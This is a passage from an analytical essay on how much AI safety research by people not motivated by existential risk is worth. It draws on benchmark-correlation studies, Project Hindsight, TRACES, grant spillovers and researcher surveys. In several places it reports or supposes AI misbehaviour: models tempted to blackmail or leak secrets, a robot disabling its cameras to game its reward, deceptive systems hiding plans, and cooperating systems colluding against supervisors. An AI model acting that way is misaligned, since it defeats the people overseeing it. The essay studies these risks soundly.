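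For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A developer would learn little more from a safety benchmark that correlated this strongly with capabilities than from another capability test. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, for work on oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
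| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resistance to older text attacks | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Expert science questions, for work on oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Knowing how likely one is to be right | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
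| Resistance to gradient-based text attacks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Ethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Correlations with the computing power used in training were much the same.

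Two measures of calibration show how this can happen. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The popular Brier score adds a model's calibration error to a second term that depends on its accuracy. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error, and its second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time also has no calibration error, but its second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears to be much safer although it is only more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure that leaves out the second term.

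The benchmarks that tracked capability were not mainly the work of people outside the existential-risk community. Scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that are better than people at a task, was popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and attracted little interest elsewhere. Both of its benchmarks tracked capability closely, while those on bias, a standard academic topic, mostly did not. Ren and colleagues criticize "safety by association", the practice of counting research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. They also blame companies that want to look responsible and researchers who want grants.

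### What a high correlation does and does not imply

Companies will keep making their models more capable, since that is what they sell. If a safety property has so far improved along with capability, it will probably keep improving even if nobody works on it for the sake of safety, so research on it may make little difference. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to move to problems that will persist or get worse as models grow.

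The study's results agree with Critch's ratings on several points, although the method is quite different. He gave robustness and preference learning one out of ten, and several benchmarks in these areas track capability. He rated fairness much higher, and most bias benchmarks don't track capability. The study doesn't cover interpretability, his top choice, because it left out areas without well-established benchmarks.

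A high correlation doesn't show that the research was useless, though. The correlation is measured across different models, whereas a safety researcher usually tries to improve a given model. Even the Brier score can be a fair test of two calibration methods on the same model. The benchmark may also track capability because the research succeeded. If every leading developer adopts a good technique, their models will be both the most capable and the safest. Ren and colleagues accept this possibility and think it would mean that researchers can move on to something else.

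The benchmark may also be a poor test of a good research area. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, mostly measures knowledge, but a method for supervising superhuman systems might still work. According to the paper, a low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is valuable either, because it may still measure nothing important.

This finding matters for the loss from topic choice, where it counts against some favourite topics of both groups. It doesn't directly affect the motivation discount within a topic. If companies would have made 90% of the progress on robustness anyway, an insider's paper and an outsider's paper on robustness lose the same share of their value, so the ratio between them stays the same.

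### Later tests with AI agents

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) later looked for the same pattern in benchmarks for agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, they ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with a general-knowledge test and GPQA, a set of questions that others had used as a safety benchmark.

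The answer depended on how the results were scored. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell unsafe records of an agent's actions from harmless ones. Its official score, F1, correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69 (2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527). That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models, even though those five can tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree.

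The choice of models mattered just as much. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues tested only nine models. With seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Their correlation was −0.64 with those seven models but 0.02 with 18. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are still a small sample, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues' figures may change too, because they ran each model once per benchmark and call all their analyses exploratory.

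They also found that more capable models tended to behave less safely (a correlation of −0.44) in fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak secrets. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several other benchmarks that more capable models are either easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own initiative. If this holds up, commercial progress will not solve these problems by itself, and research on them matters more, whoever does it.

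*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability tend to rank models similarly, while those for the same safety concept do not. Many safety concepts may have several independent parts, so the study does not attribute the disagreement to poorly built benchmarks. But a method that raises a model's score on one honesty benchmark, for example, may do little for its score on another, and both scores may be weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave.

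## How often science solves problems it was not aiming at

Learning from human feedback used parts that outsiders had built, but one example can't show how often this happens. Leech wrote in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that the question "How often do scientists inadvertently solve a problem?" deserved its own post. He thought it trivially true that seemingly unrelated work often helps, since most solutions build on something older. It is harder to say how much such work helps relative to the effort put into it. Nobody has measured this for AI safety, but people have tried to measure it in other fields since the 1960s, mainly because governments wanted to know whether curiosity-driven science repaid its cost.

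### Twenty weapons and 710 events

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports the results of a study that the US Department of Defense ordered from its research staff in July 1965 to find out which research had ended up in its weapons. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 recent weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles and a howitzer, and identified what each had that older equipment for the same job lacked. They asked the designers where each new feature came from, then asked the people the designers named, and so on until they found the person who first had the idea.

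The teams counted "events", each consisting of a novel idea and a test of whether it worked. The new howitzer had about 40% more range than the old one and was light enough for a helicopter to carry. The team studying it traced the improvement to between five and seven events, including a better steel and a method of welding aluminium. Going from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about 50 events. The teams documented a total of 710, and the project estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

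Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, summarised its results in the journal *Science* in 1967. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. They divided science into directed research, which starts from a stated problem and ends with a report to whoever posed it, and undirected research, which starts from an observation and ends with a report to other scientists. They attributed nearly 95% of the events to a recognised defence need and only 0.3%, or about two of the 710, to undirected science.

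*Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a 1967 news item in *Physics Today*, reports that scientists were still criticizing Project Hindsight, and that federal officials did not see the project as directly relevant to the usefulness of basic research in general. The preface to the project's final report likewise states that the project did not comprehensively examine the role of basic science.

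The study's design explains much of the low figure. The teams looked mainly at work done after 1945 and accepted science only from about 1935. Directed science took a median of nine years to reach a weapon, but some undirected science took 20 years or more, so the search would have missed much of it. The comparison with an older weapon also excluded everything the two had in common. Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism are used in almost every system but were not counted, because the older systems used them too. According to the Hindsight report, their uses would far outnumber the recent events. Sherwin and Isenson said that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

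Critics also objected that the project gave every event the same weight, so that the invention of the transistor counted no more than a new way to weld. The report's defence is that each advance is necessary to the finished weapon, because a transistor would do little for a missile's guidance computer if the other parts were bulky and unreliable. That is a fair point about a single weapon, but it doesn't make the advances equally hard to replace. An engineer who needs a better capacitor can probably get one by asking several laboratories to work on it. According to the report, however, people who only wanted a smaller amplifier and knew nothing of wave mechanics would probably not have invented the transistor.

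The 95% figure for defence needs depends on what counts as a need, and the economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg later argued that studies of this kind use the idea too loosely, since almost any successful innovation can be said to have met a need. A sample event in the report's appendix shows how hard it is to sort research by aim. In October 1957, physicists at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory started listening to Sputnik, the first satellite, largely out of curiosity, and began working out its orbit from the changing pitch of its radio signal. Their method led to the navigation satellite that Hindsight studied, but their laboratory existed to serve the navy, and they knew the navy's problems well.

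### A longer look back

*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned it. The study traced the events, some dating from the 1850s, that led to five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping unstable molecules for study). It classified the events as research without a practical mission, research with one, or development. About 70% were research without a mission, which was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

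TRACES gives the timing of its events, so we can check how much of its difference from Hindsight is due to the longer period it covers. Of the research without a mission, 30% was done at least 30 years before the innovation, 70% at least 20 years before and 85% at least 10 years before. For research with a mission, the figures are 22%, 38% and 62%. The table shows what a historian would have found by searching a shorter period, assuming that there were 100 events in total and that development followed the same timing as research with a mission.

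| How far back the search goes | Events without a mission | Other events | Share without a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 30 years | 49 | 23 | 68% |
| 20 years | 21 | 19 | 53% |
| 10 years | 11 | 11 | 48% |

Development probably came later than the table assumes. But even if all 30 other events fell within the last 20 years, research without a mission would still make up 41% of the events in that period. A shorter search therefore lowers the share a good deal, but leaves it far above 0.3%.

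The rest of the gap must come from what the two studies looked at and how they classified it. Two of the five innovations in TRACES are tools that scientists built for research, so their deep roots in science are unsurprising. Hindsight looked only at the new parts of weapons. What counts as a mission also depends on the definition, and a physicist with a navy contract and a general interest in crystals could be classified as doing mission research or not. Each study also reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. Hindsight, sponsored by the Defense Department, found that research for defence needs produced better weapons, while TRACES, sponsored by the National Science Foundation, found that basic research produced useful inventions.

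### Heart and lung medicine

Two physicians, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, tried to settle the question for medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They took ten major advances in treating diseases of the heart, blood vessels and lungs, such as open-heart surgery. With the help of many consultants, they identified just over 500 key articles that had made these advances possible, some far older than anything in Hindsight. About two fifths of the articles reported work that had no clinical aim at the time.

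This study comes closer to Leech's question than either of the earlier ones, because Comroe and Dripps considered whether the researchers were trying to help patients. But the result depends on which articles count as key. Any heart operation depends on anaesthesia, blood chemistry and the physics of pumps, which all depend on older work. Tracing each of them back one step further will usually turn up more work without a clinical aim. Comroe and Dripps wanted to show the value of basic research, and another pair of physicians might reasonably have chosen different articles.

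### What counting backwards leaves out

All three studies start from something that worked and trace it back to its sources. They measure what share of the useful work was unaimed, meaning that the researchers were not trying to solve the problem it later helped with, but not what share of all unaimed work was useful.

Tracing a success back to its key papers can overstate how useful unaimed research is, because it leaves out the papers that didn't help. Suppose a new treatment rests on 100 key papers, 60 by people studying the disease and 40 by people with other interests. If the 60 came out of 1,000 papers on the disease and the 40 came out of 9,000 papers on other things, then 6% of the aimed papers were useful and only 0.44% of the unaimed ones. An aimed paper was 13.5 times as likely to help, so the discount for lack of aim is 93%. Comparing only the 60 and the 40 would put the discount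 at one third.

The method also omits the 940 aimed papers that led nowhere, so it overstates the yield of both kinds of work. It overstates the yield of unaimed work more when unaimed papers outnumber aimed ones, as they usually do. The correction, which Shlegeris's 70 to 30 split also needed, is to divide the ratio of useful unaimed papers to useful aimed papers by n, the number of unaimed papers for every aimed one, and subtract the result from 1.

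| Study | Unaimed share of useful work | Discount if n = 1 | Discount if n = 10 | Discount if n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 0.3% | 99.7% | 99.97% | 99.997% |
| Comroe and Dripps | 40% | 33% | 93% | 99.3% |
| TRACES | 70% | −133% | 77% | 98% |

None of the studies reports n, on which the figures in the last three columns depend. Even TRACES, the study most favourable to undirected science, is compatible with Kovařík's 98% discount if there were about a hundred unaimed projects for each aimed one, but it is also compatible with unaimed work being more than twice as useful per project as aimed work. The three studies are therefore good evidence that unaimed work contributes a lot in total over a long enough period, as Leech claims, but they are very weak evidence about the size of the discount.

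The three studies share another selection bias, which no adjustment to n can correct. All 20 weapons worked, or at least reached production or advanced development, and so did the innovations in the other two studies. The studies leave out problems that nobody has solved, which still include the hardest ones in alignment. Even if unaimed science supplied 40% of the key papers for open-heart surgery, it may have supplied almost nothing for some disease that remains incurable.

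### A discount from the defence budget

Hindsight does contain one comparison with a denominator, although it compares funders, not individual scientists. In the years 1945 to 1963, according to the report's preface, the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology. Industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If a dollar from either source had been equally useful for weapons, the second group should have paid for nearly 40% of the events. In fact the department paid directly for 85%, and everyone else for 15%:

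**discount = 1 − (15 ÷ 6) ÷ (85 ÷ 10) = 1 − 2.5 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 71%**

So a dollar from outside the department did about 29% as much for its weapons as one of its own, a discount of about 71%. This is close to the 80% that Leech chose for the sake of argument. The report's preferred figure is that the department supported 95% of the useful knowledge directly or indirectly, because defence contractors had paid for many of the other events in the hope of winning contracts. Using that figure raises the discount to 91%, which is too high because it credits the contractors' events to the department but still counts their spending as outside money.

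These numbers are rough. The report elsewhere gives the outside spending as $7 billion, and it warns that its estimates show only orders of magnitude. The teams worked for the military, so they could probably trace military research more easily than other research. Someone might also have had the same ideas without the funding. But the measurement is of roughly the right kind, because it compares the useful results with all the money spent, including the money that achieved nothing.

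In explaining why some science paid off, the report identifies four bodies of science that mattered to an unusually large number of the weapons: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion, and transistors and related small components. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it were acutely aware of the detailed problems that design engineers faced. In 98% of the science events, the scientist seems to have been motivated chiefly by awareness of an actual problem.

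If this carries over to AI, an academic may only need to know precisely what alignment researchers can't yet do, which she could learn without sharing their fear of extinction. That would favour judging research by its content. But Hindsight can't separate the effect of knowing a problem from the effect of the salary and colleagues that came with it, because most of the people who knew the military's problems were funded by the military.

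In a sample of important scientific contributions, the report also found that the scientist and his peers often knew of each other's work but disagreed sharply about whether his approach had merit, and that he left the group and found money elsewhere. The report concludes that every field needs several sources of funds. Anyone who argues that insiders should judge all alignment research has to account for such cases, since the recognised judges of the time had turned down approaches that later went into weapons.

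### Following grants forward

The better design starts with research funding and tracks all its results, including failures. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and colleagues, 2019) did this for medicine by tracing grants from the US National Institutes of Health to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies. A patent counted if it built on published work that the grants had supported.

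Simply comparing funding with patents would mislead, because the government may put more money into areas where science is already moving fast and companies would have filed patents anyway. The economists therefore used a quirk in how the institutes award grants. Panels of scientists score proposals by scientific field, but the money comes from separate institutes, most of which deal with particular diseases. One proposal can therefore be funded while another of similar quality is not, because its institute has more money left. These differences are nearly random, so the patents that follow probably result from the funding.

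An extra $10 million in grants led to between two and three additional patents, about half of them for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This is strong evidence that unaimed research is valuable overall, but it doesn't establish how much it helps any one disease.

Suppose ten diseases have equal budgets, and each grant produces one patent for its own disease and one that is equally likely to fall on any of the other nine. For someone who cares only about the tenth disease, a grant aimed at it yields one useful patent, while a grant aimed at another disease yields an average of 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11, a discount of 89%. But nine grants aimed at the other diseases together produce an average of one patent for the tenth, so it gets half of its patents from research on other diseases. With 100 diseases, the discount rises to 99%, but each disease still gets half of its patents from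 research on the others.

Leech and Shlegeris could both accept this example. It also suggests that someone who wants progress on the tenth disease should read research on the others but almost never pay for more of it, unless it is far cheaper. Real spillovers are less even. A grant for one cancer probably helps other cancers more than it helps deafness, so the discount should be smaller for neighbouring problems. Hindsight found something similar among weapons, where more than 80% of the events were used in more than one system. Leech's relevance filter was meant to capture how close ordinary AI research is to alignment.

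All the grants in this study had a medical purpose, so it measures how research aimed at one disease contributes to work on another, not what comes of research without any practical aim. Patents are also an imperfect measure of cures, because a company can patent a drug that never works in patients.

### Tests, time and contact

Medicine and weapons fit Christiano's point about verification, because later tests separate good results from bad ones, whatever motivated the research. A doctor can try a botanist's finding in a trial and drop it if the patients get no better, even if the botanist never had patients in mind. Engineers fired missiles and saw where they landed. Hindsight counted an event only once someone had shown that the idea was feasible. The yield of unaimed work in these fields thus reflects both a large pool of ideas and an easy, reliable way to pick out the good ones.

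The medical figures are a reasonable guide for alignment problems that researchers can test in this way, such as finding planted aims. With the deceptive systems that worry Yudkowsky, an outsider's method may still be the right one, but researchers lack the process that would have picked it out of thousands in medicine. The discount should therefore be larger than any of these studies suggests, though they can't be used to estimate how much larger.

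Research with a mission and research without one also differ in timing. Sherwin and Isenson found that even highly applied research often took five to ten years to become a working part of a larger system. Suppose that ten years from now someone builds an AI system capable of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the research needed to control it follows the timing in TRACES. Then only 15% of the useful research without a mission is still to come, compared with 38% of the useful research with one. A funder would gain more from new research with a mission than the historical shares imply, leaving aside the cost of moving scientists to a new topic, while insiders would gain a good deal by searching the existing literature. AI research moves faster than the study of crystals did in 1900, so the delays may be much shorter, which would make new research without a mission matter more.

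Insiders also have to come across the work. The Hindsight report found that the movement of ideas from science to technology, and from technology to weapons, relied heavily on personal contact. According to the report, a result was most likely to be used when the scientist knew which engineers needed it and the engineers knew which scientists were working on their problem. Neither condition seems to have held for the 2002 paper on value alignment that Critch rediscovered.

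## Whether explaining or restating the problem changes what researchers do

Insiders who want academics to work on alignment can explain why AI might be an existential risk, in the hope that academics will share the concern and change their research. Or they can describe a problem that academics would find interesting anyway and say little about extinction. Explaining the risk suits doctoral students who have never come across the argument, while restating the problem suits those who have heard it and are unmoved. Neither is much use with students who need to publish a paper soon. How well each approach works therefore depends on how many researchers are in each position.

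### Familiarity with the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts what they knew about safety and what they thought of it. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 replies. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. Judging by the averages he reports, only seven or eight were safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work.

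| Idea | Meaning | Had at most heard of it | Academics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
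| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Only 37% knew more about instrumental convergence than the term, but about 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. Unfamiliar terms aren't limited to safety either. About 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory.

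About three in ten of these academics lacked the basic information, if that means knowing about the alignment problem itself. The share may be higher among the 90% who did not reply, since people with no interest in AI safety had less reason to open the survey.

People who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The gap looks larger for scalable oversight. Of those who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But that 15% is about four people out of a group of about 26, and the group probably included most of the safety researchers.

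Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. But it is just as plausible that worry leads to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Stated concern is also a poor guide to what someone will do. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both.

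### Open and closed questions

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of AI researchers in 92 countries, conducted in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 researchers with recent preprints and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into about fifty categories, placing each in up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk.

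The 3.4% is somewhat too low as a measure of the concerns that matter here, because the team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 10.4% if no answer was counted twice. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Some of that group may have had lesser failures in mind, so the true share is probably between 3% and 10%.

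AI Impacts, a research group that surveys forecasts about AI, got very different results by asking for probabilities. Its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. One version of its extinction question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

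These results are compatible. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is almost certain to spread misinformation may name misinformation as the greater worry. The first survey shows which worries come to mind unprompted, while the second shows what people say about extinction when asked.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treats researchers as forecasters and leaves no room for other concerns. The survey's results support some caution about its wording. Respondents gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the date at which every occupation could be automated at 2116. These answers are 69 years apart, though the two descriptions are close in meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods,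 also warns that a question's framing can substantially change experts' answers.

A fixed list can make experts sound even more alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about a list of 24 risks. The experts thought that, if business continues as usual, 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and humanity could recover from that.

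None of these surveys measured whether concern about extinction had shaped anyone's research. Together with Field's, they suggest that many researchers know of the problem and will give it a substantial probability when asked, but rarely think of it first. For someone who accepts Bostrom's view of the long run, a 5% chance of extinction would be an overwhelming reason to change jobs. It seems to have little effect on most of the people who gave that answer, though some may have made up a number on the spot. Restating the argument is unlikely to change what they do.

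### Lectures, readings and interviews

A lecture at Harvard in March 2026 shows how far opinions can move in an hour. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the average change per person was largest among those who knew little about the subject:

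| Familiarity beforehand | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if lack of information were the obstacle, since the argument is new only to newcomers. But the newcomers began with similar estimates to the experts, so in this audience, unlike in Field's sample, knowing less was not associated with being less concerned. The audience was also unusual, having chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the AI researchers' 5%, although the Harvard question also told them to assume that companies could proceed largely unimpeded.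 Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The audience answered the second survey right after the talk, so some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

Brief readings had less effect. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four passages. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not enough for Field to rule out chance.

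His test could easily have missed a modest effect. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each passage. If changes in agreement had a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, the standard error of the difference between two passages would be √(1/22 + 1/22), or about 0.3. A passage would then have to move readers about 0.6 points further than the news article did for the difference to be statistically significant.

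Vael Gates and Collin Burns had looked for more compelling readings. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a pilot in which 28 randomly selected authors from leading machine-learning conferences rated introductions to AI safety. The raters preferred technical pieces written for a machine-learning audience, usually by machine-learning researchers, to philosophical ones. Commenters on the write-up remarked on how well *More Is Different*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, had done compared with essays by Ajeya Cotra, who analyses AI risk.

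The popularity of Steinhardt's posts is ambiguous evidence, because a reading that makes fewer controversial claims will get more agreement. The posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a researcher can approve of them without accepting anything controversial. The pilot also did not test whether anyone who liked the posts did anything differently afterward.

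Gates came closest to measuring whether explaining the problem changes what researchers do. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and the risks from advanced systems. Gates had picked 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML. Five to six months later, Gates asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to "take any new actions in your work". *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted replied. 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work.

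That is a high rate for one conversation, and the follow-up ended before ChatGPT's release made AI a common topic of discussion. However, the 15% is only about 12 people, and a "yes" could mean anything from reading one paper to starting a new project. Strangely, none of those 12 had said in the interview that they were interested in doing alignment research. Gates also had no comparison group, so some of the changes might have happened anyway, and researchers may have said "yes" to be kind to someone they had enjoyed talking to.

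### From changed opinions to changed research

We can put an upper limit on the effect of such interviews by assuming that everyone who reported a new action fully acquired the motive. Suppose that 100 researchers already work on relevant topics, as in Kovařík's question, and that 15 of them acquire it. The table gives the value of their combined work as an equivalent number of insiders.

| Motivation discount | Before | After | Ratio |
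|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 91.5 | 1.02 |
| 80% | 20 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 98% | 2 | 16.7 | 8.4 |

If safety research loses 98% of its value when done without concern for existential risk, Kovařík's "huge gains" would follow. But most of Gates's interviewees did not work on relevant topics, and taking a new action is very different from adopting a new motive. Yudkowsky, who puts little faith in persuasion, could accept all of Gates's results and still expect them to produce no useful alignment research.

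Nobody seems to have checked what the interviewees later published. Because Gates selected people at random, one could compare the later papers of everyone invited, including those who declined, with those of authors from the same conferences who were not invited. In 2022 about 1% of papers at the three big machine-learning conferences were on the safety of advanced systems, so about one person in a random group of 92 would have been working on it anyway. If the interviews had moved 15% of the group into the field, there would be about 14 more, which would be easy to see. If only two had moved, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison gets harder every year, because by 2026 the share had risen to 8.3%, or seven or eight people in such a group.

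Gates also found that researchers who thought the arguments for AI risk were invalid had lower h-indices on average. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The most successful academics are therefore not obviously the hardest to persuade, although citations also vary with age and subfield.

### Problems that need no such motive

Restating a problem avoids the need to persuade anyone. The best-known attempt is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three colleagues. They acknowledged the public discussion of superintelligent systems but thought people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios. Their example was a cleaning robot. It should not knock over a vase to finish sooner, or switch off its cameras so that it sees no dirt. It should learn what its owner wants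 without asking all the time, and avoid experimenting with a wet mop near an electrical socket. It should also notice when habits that worked in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Each of these stands for a general problem that a student can study in a simulation: side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and changes in conditions after training. At least three of the five have close counterparts among the eight types of risk that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh later found in their review of mostly peer-reviewed papers. This is consistent with the restatement having worked but doesn't prove it, because engineers already studied exploration and changed conditions before 2016, and many of the papers in the review would probably exist without the cleaning robot example.

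*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, was another restatement for academics. A later forum series called *Pragmatic AI Safety* explains why it took the form it did. In the fifth post, Hendrycks and a co-author write that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post then goes through many of the same areas again and gives the reasons that the paper had left out. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, do much the same. Setting the two kinds of reason side by side shows which problems are easy to restate:

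| Problem | A reason that needs no concern about extinction | The reason connected with existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Attackers can fool today's systems | A powerful system could exploit flaws in the objective it is pursuing |
| Anomaly detection | Operators want a warning of unusual inputs | It might reveal a new and dangerous goal early |
| Honesty | Users want outputs that match what the model represents as true | A deceptive system could hide its plans until nobody can stop it |
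| Defence against cyberattacks | Organisations want to keep intruders out | Thieves could steal and spread a dangerous model |
| Power aversion | Hard to find | A misaligned system that gains power could permanently disempower humanity |

Honesty is near the top of the scale. Hendrycks and his co-author called the idea of faithful outputs "a very easy sell" to machine-learning researchers and predicted that the area would soon be less neglected. Power aversion, which means getting a system to avoid more power than its task requires, is at the other end. Only a handful of people worked on it in 2022. A power-averse system is less useful to customers, especially armies, and few buyers would pay for that.

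Cooperative AI restates the problem starting from a different discipline. It studies how AI systems can cooperate with people and each other to everyone's benefit. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, introduced the subject with problems ranging from driving on a motorway and scheduling meetings to keeping the peace and preparing for pandemics. A game theorist can work on these without any view about extinction. Hendrycks and Mazeika value the same research because cooperation makes conflict less likely and might allow well-behaved systems to work together to restrain a misaligned one.

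Work that serves one purpose can fail to serve the other. Systems that are very good at cooperating with each other may also be good at colluding against the people who supervise them, and a contest that rewards only joint success would not penalise collusion. Someone concerned about existential risk would want to test for it. Critch had also rated multi-agent reinforcement learning, the nearest established area in his table, only two out of ten for helpfulness.

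Baum made the general case for this approach in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015). Many people have little interest in the distant future, so he asked how much of the work against catastrophes depends on persuading them to care about it. He pointed out that many catastrophes could happen soon, so people may act to protect themselves and their communities. Many protective measures also have benefits unrelated to catastrophe, and organisations can make them part of what they already do. Baum thought one or both of these reasons could motivate most of the measures, and that these would address most of the total threat, but that some measures make sense only to people who care about the far future.

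Better defence against cyberattacks belongs to the first group, since a company that protects its computers from ordinary thieves also protects any dangerous model stored on them. Power aversion seems to belong to the second. If Baum is right, restating problems will bring in a good deal of help with most of the agenda, but only insiders will work on the rest. That remainder may matter more than its size suggests if other work cannot replace it.

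### Asking authors to analyse the risk themselves

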